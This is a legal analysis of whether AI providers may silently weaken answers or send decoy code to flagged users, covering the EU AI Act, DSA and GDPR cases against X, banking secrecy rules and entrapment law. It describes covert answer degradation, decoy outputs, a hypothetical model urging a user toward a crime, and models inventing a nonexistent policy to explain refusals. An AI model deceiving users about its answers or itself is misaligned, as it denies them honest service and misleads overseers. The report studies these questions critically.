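Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give businesses that build on it documentation that lets them understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Act calls these businesses "downstream providers" and uses "deployer" for anyone who uses an AI system professionally. This report continues to use "deployer" for a business that builds the provider's model into its own product.

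Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, the provider's acceptable use policy, the formats the model accepts and some information about its training data. The list doesn't mention safeguards or deliberate reductions in quality, but the documentation must still give deployers a good understanding of the model's limitations. A company that sells a tool for building AI systems can't understand the tool's limitations if the provider has secretly made the underlying model worse at that work.

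The provider could reasonably reply that Article 53 is about the model, while a classifier that alters answers at runtime belongs to the service around it. This argument might work for an instruction that the provider adds to the user's prompt. It is less convincing when the provider retrains part of the model, which was one of the three methods Anthropic named.

A provider could also claim confidentiality, because the Act protects trade secrets. That would justify keeping the exact triggers private, since an abuser could use them to avoid the safeguard. But the provider can disclose that the safeguard exists without revealing how it works, so confidentiality wouldn't justify hiding its existence.

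Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. That was inadequate notice for a monthly subscriber, but Article 53 requires documentation, and a system card is documentation. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable argument that it complied, at least if it pointed deployers to the card. The argument would be stronger if the card had explained how much worse the answers would be. A provider that told nobody would have a much weaker argument.

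The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns these duties into practical steps. It is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the code's three transparency measures: keeping documentation up to date, providing relevant information, and ensuring the information's quality and integrity. Signatories record the details in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks some items for deployers and others only for regulators. Signatories must give deployers the items marked for them, even if deployers don't ask.

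According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories also agree to give deployers, within 14 days of a request, enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to confidentiality. A company that builds on Claude could therefore ask Anthropic whether it ever weakens answers without saying so, and on what subjects. A false reply would break the commitment to accurate information and would be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

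Ordinary users can't make such a request, and the code asks signatories only to consider whether they could publish more. Article 53 also exempts free and open-source models, which anyone can download, from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risks, the Act's term for dangers from the most powerful models. A developer who released a smaller open model with built-in decoys like those *Fool's Gold* tested might not have to tell deployers about them under this article.

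### What applied in June 2026

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It did not postpone the duties most relevant to deliberately misleading suspected abusers.

The ban on harmful deception has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The two bans that the Omnibus added began on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI began on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Cobalt confirms that the Omnibus did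 not change this date.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was already subject to Articles 5 and 53 for any EU customers, but not yet to Article 50. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, nearly two months after Anthropic had made the safeguard visible. Under Article 53, a provider that hid a similar limit today could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

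## Must a flagged user be told?

No known law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI provider to disclose every answer it restricts. European data-protection law comes closest. A provider that uses software to restrict someone's account probably has to tell them if the effect is significant, and almost any user can ask what suspicions the provider has recorded about them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires reasons more explicitly, but it concerns services that store what users post and probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot answer. Statutes require banks to hide some suspicions from their customers, but no such statute is known for AI providers.

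### A banner for everyone, or a message to one user

Suppose a provider puts a policy notice in a banner above the chat box: "We give weaker answers to some questions about software security." The clinic's programmer reads it, asks for a review of her code and gets a list of trivial flaws. She may check the answer elsewhere, but she has no specific decision to complain about.

The banner could satisfy consumer law, which mainly concerns whether a company left its customers with a false belief about the product. Laws about decisions on individuals are meant to let a person challenge a decision, which she can't do unless she knows about it. American lenders, for example, must tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons or how to get them. A poster in the branch saying that the bank rejects some applicants wouldn't be enough. A provider could therefore comply with consumer law and still break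 a law that requires individual notice.

The Oversight Board is an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) recommends that AI companies give individual users "clear and specific notice" whenever legal restrictions, company policy or government pressure affect an answer. This would cover silent degradation, but the recommendation is not binding.

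The Board's research also suggests that the model shouldn't write the notice. The Board asked ten models for political flyers and poems. Some refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. As far as the Board could tell, the policy didn't exist. If the programmer asked the model whether it had held anything back, its answer might be just as unreliable. A notice is more trustworthy if it comes from the system that applied the restriction.

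### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services treat the content their users provide. Article 14 requires a service to explain in its terms how it restricts users' content, including its use of algorithms and human reviewers, and to apply those restrictions proportionately.

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give that user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the service did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can appeal. The duty covers hiding or demoting content and suspending an account or part of the service. The user must get the statement by the time the restriction starts.

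Article 17 has an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, such as spam from fake accounts. Lawmakers evidently saw that a notice can help someone evade moderation, yet they made no general exception for suspected abusers.

Under Article 20, users of online platforms can complain free of charge for at least six months after a restriction, and the company can't use software alone to decide the complaint. An online platform is a hosting service, such as a social network, that also shows users' content to the public. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

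### Is a chatbot covered?

Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in that category. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

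According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this result in February, saying the law should look at what a service does. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) warns that other assistants with live web search could be next. Before the decision, the category contained only Google Search and Bing, so Claude wasn't in it.

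The designation gives a flagged user limited help, because Articles 17 and 20 cover hosting services and platforms, and a service doesn't become either one when the Commission designates it as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that ChatGPT's chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, and that its status under the DSA is still open.

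A user could argue that a chatbot is a hosting service because it stores her conversations. Her prompt is information she provided, and if the provider limits its help because the prompt breaks its terms, it has arguably suspended part of the service. This is a decent argument if the provider locks her account or deletes her saved chats. It is weaker if the provider degrades an answer, because the DSA mostly covers what companies do to their users' content, and the answer is the provider's own content. No court is known to have decided the point.

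The answer may differ for a chatbot inside a social network. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that the Commission has indicated that large AI models could come under the DSA if a company built them into a service the Commission had already designated. The obvious example is X's chatbot Grok, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026. Article 17 applies if X hides a post that a user made with Grok, but it isn't clear that it would apply to a private answer from Grok.

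Designation could also expose a hidden safeguard. From around the start of 2027, OpenAI must submit to independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and assess the risks that ChatGPT poses, including those to fundamental rights. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. An auditor might discover that ChatGPT secretly weakens some answers, though the programmer still wouldn't learn whether it had weakened hers.

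### How X hid a user and didn't tell him

The best European precedent on secret restrictions concerns a user who was flagged by mistake. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher and privacy activist, had used Twitter, now X, since 2008 and paid for a Premium account. On 11 October 2023 he posted about an EU plan to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. He quoted the objection that the plan would scan hundreds of millions of people's chats to find a fairly small number of criminals, and linked to a news article. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system flagged it as possible child exploitation.

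X stopped showing Mekić's account and posts in searches, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw his posts in their timelines, a practice often called shadow banning. X didn't tell him. He found out two days later, when other users mentioned that they couldn't find him, and when he asked X about it he got a stock reply. On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, concluded that it was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. X didn't tell him which post had led to the restriction until January 2024.

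Mekić sued twice, without a lawyer. In a small-claims case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had broken its contract with him. X argued that the main functions of his account had kept working, and that its terms let it stop any part of the paid service "at any time and for any reason". The judge held that Mekić hadn't received the service he paid for, and that X couldn't rely on such sweeping terms because they were unfair to a consumer. Fighting child abuse material would have justified a restriction, but his post wasn't such material, and an automated system's suspicion that it was didn't justify one. The judge awarded him $1.87, part of his subscription fee.

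The judge also found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA. Reducing the visibility of a whole account counted as restricting the posts in it, and none of X's messages gave Mekić proper reasons or told him how to appeal. X said it handled too many posts to be expected to send such statements. The judge answered that large platforms have more obligations under the DSA. But he refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić knew by then why X had restricted him and hadn't claimed any harm from the missing statement.

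Two commentaries overstate the DSA ruling. In *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, Golunova (2024) writes that the court declared a violation of Article 17. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) counts the $1.87 as the first damages award under the DSA, although the judge awarded it for breach of contract. The one order Mekić won under the DSA required X to give him a usable point of contact under Article 12 or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. X had complained at the hearing that this kind of procedure allows no appeal.

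### "Suspected abuser" is personal data

Mekić's second case relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court has held that this includes opinions and assessments. A label such as "suspected abuser" on a named account is therefore personal data even if it is wrong. The account holder can ask to see the label under Article 15 and ask the company to correct it under Article 16.

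Article 22 generally bars fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human review.

A different judge of the Amsterdam District Court (2024) applied these rules to X on 4 July. X argued that software had not made the decision, because people had set the system's parameters. The judge rejected this argument because nobody with the power to change the outcome had reviewed Mekić's case before X restricted him. The same reasoning would apply to any AI provider that argued its engineers had chosen its classifier's threshold.

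The judge also found the effect on Mekić significant. He used the account to promote himself professionally, and a suspicion of child abuse could have had grave consequences if X had passed it to the American organisation that collects such reports. (X said that it hadn't.) X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, and explained what might follow, so that he could object. The judge faulted X for this failure to inform him, not for restricting the account while it investigated.

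The court ordered X to give Mekić his data, including labels, reputation scores and the log of actions on his account, which X keeps in a system called Guano. It set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The court didn't order X to reveal its algorithm, which Mekić hadn't asked for, or to search for a blacklist that he hadn't shown he was on.

X tried to supply data under a non-disclosure agreement, and a court later refused to lift the penalty, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X also blacked out much of the log, claiming trade secrets, and appealed. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly ruled against X on 14 April 2026. The judges read the full log and considered each of X's objections. For most entries, X had described only a general risk that people would evade its systems. X could withhold employees' names. It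 could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because these might show bot operators how fast its defences respond, but it had to give the dates.

Irion, Leerssen and Metikos had argued in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for the appeal, that this kind of access creates only a limited risk of evasion. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the ruling applied Article 15 without reinterpreting it. In a similar case, a court in Ghent, Belgium, found that Meta had broken the GDPR by failing to tell a shadow-banned user about its automated decisions, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

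Two rulings by the EU's highest court support this approach. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency had scored a loan applicant on how likely she was to repay, and a lender had turned her down. The agency said the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, a provider that marks a user as dangerous could be responsible under Article 22 even if a deployer cuts the user off.

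In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman failed an automated credit check for a phone contract worth about €10 a month. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Amsterdam appeal judges did essentially the same.

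In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is not known to have become law. Britain has already relaxed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but requires companies to tell people about significant ones and let them contest the result. Both changes concern when software may decide, and neither lets a company keep a significant decision secret.

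### From a hidden account to a weakened answer

A provider that silently weakened every answer to one person's account for a month would be in much the same position as X. Software would have made a decision that could affect her work, and she wouldn't know about it, so the provider would probably have to tell her.

By contrast, a single weakened answer might waste a hobbyist's evening, which is hard to call a significant effect. The effect on the clinic's programmer could be serious if she relied on the review, but the classifier would flag her without any information about whether she would. Fable 5's hidden safeguard responded to the subject of each request, so most people it affected probably couldn't have used Article 22. An engineer who asked about training infrastructure every day would have had a better case.

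The right of access doesn't depend on a significant effect, and the Amsterdam judge confirmed that a user doesn't have to justify her request. She can therefore ask what flags a provider holds on her without any evidence that it has flagged her. This is valuable because nobody is likely to alert her. Other users noticed that Mekić had vanished from search, but only the programmer sees her code review, and it looks normal.

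Her request would work only if the provider had kept a record linked to her. Anthropic usually keeps Fable 5 traffic for no more than 30 days, so a user who read about the hidden safeguard in August would probably have asked too late. A provider might also say that it handles a business customer's data only on that customer's behalf, and that she should ask the clinic. That argument is weak when the data is a suspicion score that the provider created for its own purposes.

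Correction is also awkward, because a record that reads "cybersecurity classifier: 0.91" is an accurate record of the classifier's output. She objects that the score is a bad guide to whether she is a thief. The EU's highest court judges accuracy by the purpose for which a company holds the data, so she can reasonably argue that the provider must at least add a note that she was wrongly flagged.

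The contract ruling is the easiest to apply to AI providers, though it covers only consumers. A subscriber who pays for a model and secretly gets a weaker one could argue, as Mekić did, that he hasn't received the agreed service, and that a term letting the provider change anything at any time is unfair. The provider would have a stronger defence if its terms specifically described the restriction.

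A decoy answer would be hard to keep secret from someone who uses her right of access. The provider could withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the classifier's threshold, but it couldn't lawfully send her a false account of her own data. It would have to tell her that it had flagged her or find a legal ground for withholding that fact.

### When the law orders silence

Banks have a legal ground for not telling customers that they have been reported. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government may not tell anyone involved about the report. Federal law also protects the bank from being sued for making the report or not telling the customer. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years. EU law has a similar ban and requires member states to limit the customer's right of access to data about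 the report.

The reason is that a money launderer who learns of the report can move the money or destroy evidence. AI providers defend hidden safeguards on the same grounds. The secrecy can also harm innocent customers, because a bank may delay a payment without being able to explain why, as HSBC did in the dispute behind *Shah v. HSBC*.

But legislators, not the bank, decided that secrecy is justified despite its drawbacks. They did so for a defined kind of suspicion, and the bank's report goes to a public authority that can investigate. An AI provider that secretly degrades an answer sets the rule itself, applies it, and may be the only party that ever knows.

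The banking rules forbid a bank to reveal its report, but they don't authorise it to falsify the service. Nothing in these laws allows a bank to credit a suspected launderer with 90% of a deposit while his statement shows the full amount, which would be the banking equivalent of silent degradation. Staff may be tempted to invent an excuse for a late payment, since "I can't discuss it" could itself give the report away. But the American statute protects a bank that fails to give notice, and doesn't mention one that invents an excuse.

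AI providers have some narrower grounds for silence. British data-protection law lets a company withhold personal data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and Dutch law has a comparable exception where secrecy is necessary and proportionate. A provider could use these exceptions to avoid telling a suspected thief that it had flagged him. If courts are as strict here as the Amsterdam appeal judges were about trade secrets, it would need a concrete reason in his case. These exceptions wouldn't have helped Anthropic hide its limits on AI development, because training a language model isn't a crime.

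In the United States, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the law limits their liability for doing so, but it doesn't appear to forbid them from telling the user about the report. A court can separately order a service not to tell a user that the government has demanded his data, which could include his chat logs. Such an order would require the provider to keep quiet about the demand but would not authorize it to send him a false answer.

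## Is it entrapment?

Deliberately misleading a suspected abuser is almost certainly not entrapment. Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, so a user can't sue a company for it. In American federal courts, the defence also fails if a private company tempted the user without the government's involvement. Even if a provider were working for the police, a decoy answer would usually come after the user had asked for help with a crime, and courts don't treat help for a willing criminal as inducement. The defence becomes more plausible if the government directs the provider and the model itself suggests or urges the crime. No court is known to have ruled on entrapment by an AI provider, so these conclusions come from cases about undercover officers, informers and searches of online accounts.

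### What the defence requires

Entrapment is a defense to a criminal charge, though people often use the word for any unfair trick. Suppose a thief asks a model for code to break into a clinic's server and receives a decoy. He could raise entrapment only if prosecutors charged him with a crime.

The federal entrapment defence applies when the government induced the crime and the defendant wasn't predisposed to commit it. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a government agent repeatedly asked a man for illegal liquor and appealed to him as a fellow war veteran. The Supreme Court held that a jury should consider whether this was entrapment. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an agent pretended to be suffering from drug withdrawal and begged the defendant to help him buy drugs. The Court ruled that this was entrapment as a matter of law.

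The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had legally bought two magazines containing photographs of naked boys. Congress changed the law within three months, and postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list. Over the next 26 months, two agencies wrote to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. Several of the letters attacked censorship and defended sexual freedom. Jacobson eventually ordered an illegal magazine. When agents searched his home, they found only the two old magazines and the government's mailings.

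The Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. Where the government has induced a crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before agents first approached him. Jacobson's eagerness in 1987 didn't prove that, because the government might have created it. Justice O'Connor pointed out in dissent that agents had offered him illegal material only twice and he had ordered it both times. She thought earlier letters that proposed no crime shouldn't count as the first approach.

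The ruling still permits ordinary stings. If someone promptly accepts an agent's offer to sell him drugs, that is good evidence that he was already willing to buy them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*, a defendant may deny committing the crime and still claim that, if he did commit it, the government entrapped him.

### States that judge the police

Some states use an objective test, which looks at what the police did and its likely effect on other people. Section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, contains a version, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Entrapment* statute follows its wording. An official, or someone cooperating with one, must have induced or encouraged the offence to obtain evidence of it. They must have done this either by knowingly lying to make the person believe that the conduct was legal, or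 by using methods that created a substantial risk of drawing in people who weren't ready to commit the offence.

A decoy answer normally fits neither description. The provider lies about whether the code works, and the attacker knows that breaking into a server is illegal. Telling a hesitant user that he could lawfully enter any badly protected server would come closer, but a model's hallucinated reassurance wouldn't count, because the official or helper must know that it is false. A provider that sends decoys to waste attackers' time also doesn't meet the purpose requirement, because it isn't trying to collect evidence for a trial.

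The New York State Senate's *Entrapment* page describes a similar rule, which requires "active inducement or encouragement" by a public servant or someone cooperating with one. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Entrapments* explains that California's test is how the police conduct would affect a normally law-abiding person, and that the defendant's own inclinations don't decide the outcome.

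The objective defence may not cover several of the requests that most worry AI providers. Hawaii, which also drew on the Code, excludes offences that cause or threaten bodily harm to anyone other than the entrapper. Commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature quotes the Code's explanation that much of the reason for the defence disappears in such cases, since the public would probably demand that the officers be punished too. Someone who tried to poison a neighbour with a decoy recipe might therefore have no entrapment defence in Hawaii, even if the police had written the recipe.

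### Help that the user asked for

Inducement means more than giving someone an opportunity to commit a crime. In *United States of America v. William Clarett* (2018), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed forms it can take, including pressure, threats, promises of reward, appeals to friendship and "fraudulent representations". A decoy is a fraudulent representation, but the fraud has to bring about the crime, and the thief asked for a way into the server before the provider deceived him.

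In *The Government Beguiled Me*, the philosopher Gideon Yaffe (2005) distinguishes taking bait from giving in to temptation. If police leave a door unlocked and wait, a thief who walks in has taken bait. They have tempted him, in Yaffe's sense, only if they present the theft to him as a theft and invite him to commit it. A model that answers a criminal request does not invite the user to commit the crime in this way.

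Supplying the means to commit a crime isn't enough for entrapment either. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), which Yaffe discusses, an undercover agent gave a man a scarce ingredient for making methamphetamine. The Supreme Court rejected his entrapment defence because he had been looking for the ingredient and had obtained it before. A provider that supplies code that can't work contributes less to the crime than that agent did.

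The user's best reply is that he hadn't made up his mind when he asked. He might have dropped the idea if the model had refused, but the decoy made the break-in look easy. This could well be true of some people. However, the jury at Jacobson's trial heard that agents can make a crime easier, and even take part in acts essential to it, without entrapping someone already disposed to commit it.

The entrapment argument is stronger if the model takes the lead. Suppose a user asks how criminals sell stolen medical records, a question a journalist might also ask. The model suggests that he try the clinic, offers to write the code and, when he hesitates, assures him that nobody will be hurt. When he drops the subject, the model raises it again the next day. This looks like persuasion, and it builds up much as the campaign against Jacobson did. One of the inspectors who wrote to Jacobson used "mirroring",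 reflecting back whatever interests the target expressed. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could do much the same without anyone planning it.

Systems that bait users to test a suspicion, such as the active honeypot described earlier, therefore carry more risk than decoys that only answer requests. An unprompted offer of stolen passwords might induce someone to commit a crime, though a neutral question about what the user wants the code for would hardly do so.

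If the government did induce the crime, a classifier's score would be poor evidence of predisposition. The Supreme Court gave little weight to Jacobson's old magazines because they showed only a general inclination, and he could have acted on much of it legally. Most questions about security flaws are equally ambiguous. A request to break into a named clinic is much better evidence, particularly if the user made it before the model suggested anything.

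A clean record doesn't support an entrapment defense if nobody induced the defendant to commit the crime. The notes to the Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, cite a ruling that lack of predisposition is irrelevant without inducement.

### Why a private tempter doesn't count

Federal courts generally refuse to recognise private entrapment. In *United States of America v. William R. Perl* (1978), the Fourth Circuit declined a defendant's request to adopt the defence, noting that cases which required the involvement of government agents were "legion". If a provider acted alone, a user would therefore have no entrapment defence, even if repeated prompting from its model led him to commit a crime he would never otherwise have considered.

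This result is odd because the person being tempted usually can't tell whether the messages come from a criminal or an undercover officer. A criminal and an officer posing as one might send identical messages to two people, urging them to rob the same warehouse. If both people give in, and neither had thought of robbery before, only the one who heard from the officer can plead entrapment.

Yaffe calls this the problem of private entrapment. The distinction is easiest to explain if the defence exists to discipline the government, but the federal test is about the defendant's disposition, which is the same whether the government or a private party did the tempting. Yaffe argues that even this test can justify the distinction, because of the two defendants, only the one tempted by a private party deserves legal punishment. An American court rejected the whole defence in 1864 because God hadn't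 excused Eve when she blamed the serpent.

*Clarett* shows how strictly courts can apply the rule. William Clarett was in jail awaiting trial for murder when a fellow inmate, Derek Petty, suggested he might know someone who could kill the only eyewitness. Petty, who hoped to earn a lighter sentence by informing on other prisoners, wrote to prosecutors. They interviewed him and gave him a wiretapped phone, which he used to introduce Clarett to an undercover detective. Clarett later paid the detective $510 towards the killing.

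The Eighth Circuit held that Petty had acted for himself until the government recruited him, so anything he had done to encourage Clarett before then was "simply irrelevant". After that, he had merely provided an opportunity. An AI provider could likewise begin as a private actor and later become a state agent. If it sends the thief a decoy on its own initiative and reports him to the FBI, which then asks it to keep him talking, sending the decoy remains a private act. Only messages sent after the FBI's request could support an entrapment defence.

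### When a provider acts for the government

For entrapment, the Eighth Circuit required actual authority to act for the government, which the government must have given in some way. A provider's wish to please the authorities wouldn't be enough, just as Petty's hope of leniency wasn't. The Model Penal Code's standard, a person "acting in cooperation" with an official, may be easier to meet.

Courts have examined the relationship between online services and the government much more often in cases about searches than in cases about entrapment. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government and its agents, so defendants argue that the company that scanned their files acted as a government agent. A court might apply a different test to entrapment, but these rulings are the closest guide to whether judges would treat an AI provider as a government agent.

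In the Tenth Circuit case *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had detected that one of the four images attached to an email matched a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity. Congress had given it law enforcement powers that no other private body had, and up to 75% of its budget came from the federal government.

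Gorsuch added that NCMEC would be a government agent even if it were private, because the government knew of its work and accepted it, and NCMEC meant to help the police. It didn't matter that the law allowed the analyst to open the email but didn't require it, or that an agent might also have its own purposes. An AI provider therefore couldn't avoid being treated as a government agent merely by showing that its decoys served its business interests.

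Two courts have declined to treat the companies that do the scanning as government agents. In *United States v. Guard* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed that NCMEC was governmental but found no proof that Kik, a messaging app, had acted as its agent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the same result for Google in *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak* in February 2026. Google had scanned a user's photographs, an employee had looked at the four files its system flagged, and the authorities became involved only after Google reported them. Google also had its own reason to keep such material off its service. Federal law requires companies to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search.

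The Wisconsin judges noted that federal appeals courts and other state supreme courts had ruled the same way "seemingly without exception". In May, the Seventh Circuit also held that a cloud storage company's search of a customer's files was private, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026). A provider that designs its own decoys to protect its service and reports a user afterwards would probably be a private party too.

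Direct government involvement in a particular conversation would be different. The Wisconsin court contrasted Google's scan with an earlier case in which police and hospital staff had worked together to give an arrested man laxatives because they thought he had swallowed a bag of heroin. The treatment had a medical purpose, but it was still a government search because it was a joint endeavour. An FBI agent who helped a provider's staff decide what their model should tell a suspect would be taking part in a similar joint endeavour.

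The government's knowledge alone is less likely to make a provider a state agent. Under the Tenth Circuit's usual test, a court considers whether the government knew of the conduct and acquiesced in it, and whether the private party meant to help law enforcement. But the same court previously held that regulating the bail industry didn't turn bounty hunters into state agents. Officials who had merely read a provider's decoy policy, or even pressed for a stricter one, would be similarly distant from any one user's case.

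Legislation could bring AI providers closer to being government agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways as government agents when they tested employees for drugs and alcohol, including under rules that allowed testing without requiring it. Those rules overrode conflicting state laws, and employees couldn't refuse the tests. A statute that authorised decoys, overrode state consumer law and stopped users from opting out would look rather similar. In the *Columbia Law Review*, Park (2025) considers whether the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would make online services report certain drug crimes, would turn those services into government agents.

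Some judges would not treat a provider as a government agent even if the government had given it an order. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, described a 2024 ruling in which a federal trial judge in Nevada considered Google a private actor even though the government had ordered it to preserve a copy of a man's email account. The ruling is surprising, and an order to preserve a copy is very different from an order to deceive someone.

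### England and the European Court of Human Rights

Entrapment isn't a defence in English law, but a judge can stop the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process or exclude the evidence. In the House of Lords case *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Nicholls explained that the state can't lure people into crime and then prosecute them for it. But the police may give someone an "unexceptional opportunity" to offend by behaving much as other people might in the circumstances.

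Lord Hoffmann gave the example of officers investigating thefts from vehicles in Essex, who left a van open with cartons of cigarettes in view and arrested the men who took them. This was acceptable because it was an authorised investigation of a real problem. If one officer had done the same on his own in a place with no such problem, it would have been an abuse of state power. Police who wanted an AI provider to bait its users would presumably also need some reason to suspect the group they were targeting.

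The closest English ruling on private decoys is the Court of Appeal's *R v TL* (2018). A man from a group called Predator Hunters joined a dating chatroom and posed as a 14-year-old girl. Someone using TL's phone arranged for the girl to come to TL's flat for sex. The group arrived instead, and the police arrested TL. The trial judge applied the rules for undercover police to the group and stopped the prosecution.

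The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a new trial. The principles in *Looseley* concern misuse of state power, and this case involved none. A private person's conduct could still be so grossly improper that a court should refuse to hear the case, but the judges knew of no reported case in which this had happened. They also found that the phone's user had "made all the running". The decoy had proposed a time to visit, but only after the user had asked for sex and suggested meeting. A model that offers the next step in a plan its user has already described might be treated as leniently.

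The European Court of Human Rights considers entrapment under the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two undercover police officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin. The court held that they had instigated the offence and that his trial was unfair. But when a man named Shannon complained that an undercover journalist had drawn him into a drug offence, the court dismissed his application as manifestly unfounded, because the state's only role had been to prosecute him on information from a third party. Like the English courts, it left open the possibility that evidence from private entrapment could make a trial unfair.

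### The break-in that could never have worked

Suppose the thief asks the model for a program to break into the clinic's server and copy patient records. The classifier flags him, and the provider sends a program that looks convincing but can't get past the login page. He runs it that night. When it fails, he asks the model what went wrong and tries a second version. The clinic notices, the police trace him, and prosecutors charge him with attempted computer intrusion.

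The thief generally couldn't defend himself against a charge of attempt, in either the United States or England, by arguing that the program could never have worked. Lawyers call this argument factual impossibility. He meant to break in and did what he thought would achieve it. TL faced a charge of attempt although the girl he allegedly planned to meet didn't exist. In a New York case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a man with attempting to send obscene material to a minor, although the supposed 13-year-old was an undercover agent.

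The Model Penal Code makes an exception for absurd methods, letting a judge reduce or dismiss a charge if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant posed a danger. This might help someone who tried to hack a server by reciting a spell, but it probably wouldn't help the thief, who would have used working code if he'd had any.

He must also have gone far enough towards committing the crime. Federal law generally requires a "substantial step", and English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. Asking a chatbot for code probably isn't enough, but running the code against the clinic's server clearly is. A decoy can therefore affect whether a crime takes place. A refusal might have stopped him at the preparatory stage, whereas the decoy gave him something to run. The patients' records would be safe either way, but he would have committed an offence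 by running the decoy.

Suppose the clinic's programmer asks for a script to test her own software and gets a decoy containing the wrong address, so that she probes a stranger's server. She wouldn't need an entrapment defence, because she didn't intend to enter anyone else's system, and without that intent she hasn't attempted to break in. If false instructions injure someone, civil liability is a separate question.

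### What the chat log proves

The log would be strong evidence of what the thief wanted, because it records his request in his own words before the provider deceived him. His complaint that the program failed would help prove that he had believed it would work and had tried it.

The Court of Appeal's *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018) shows how much a long conversation can reveal. Haroon Syed, a young man in London, spent months messaging a Security Service officer who was posing as a fellow extremist. The prosecution's schedule of the online conversations had 876 entries. Syed himself asked for a machine gun and a suicide vest, and he repeatedly pressed the officer for progress. When the officer said that weapons would cost money, Syed looked for cheaper ways to get them.

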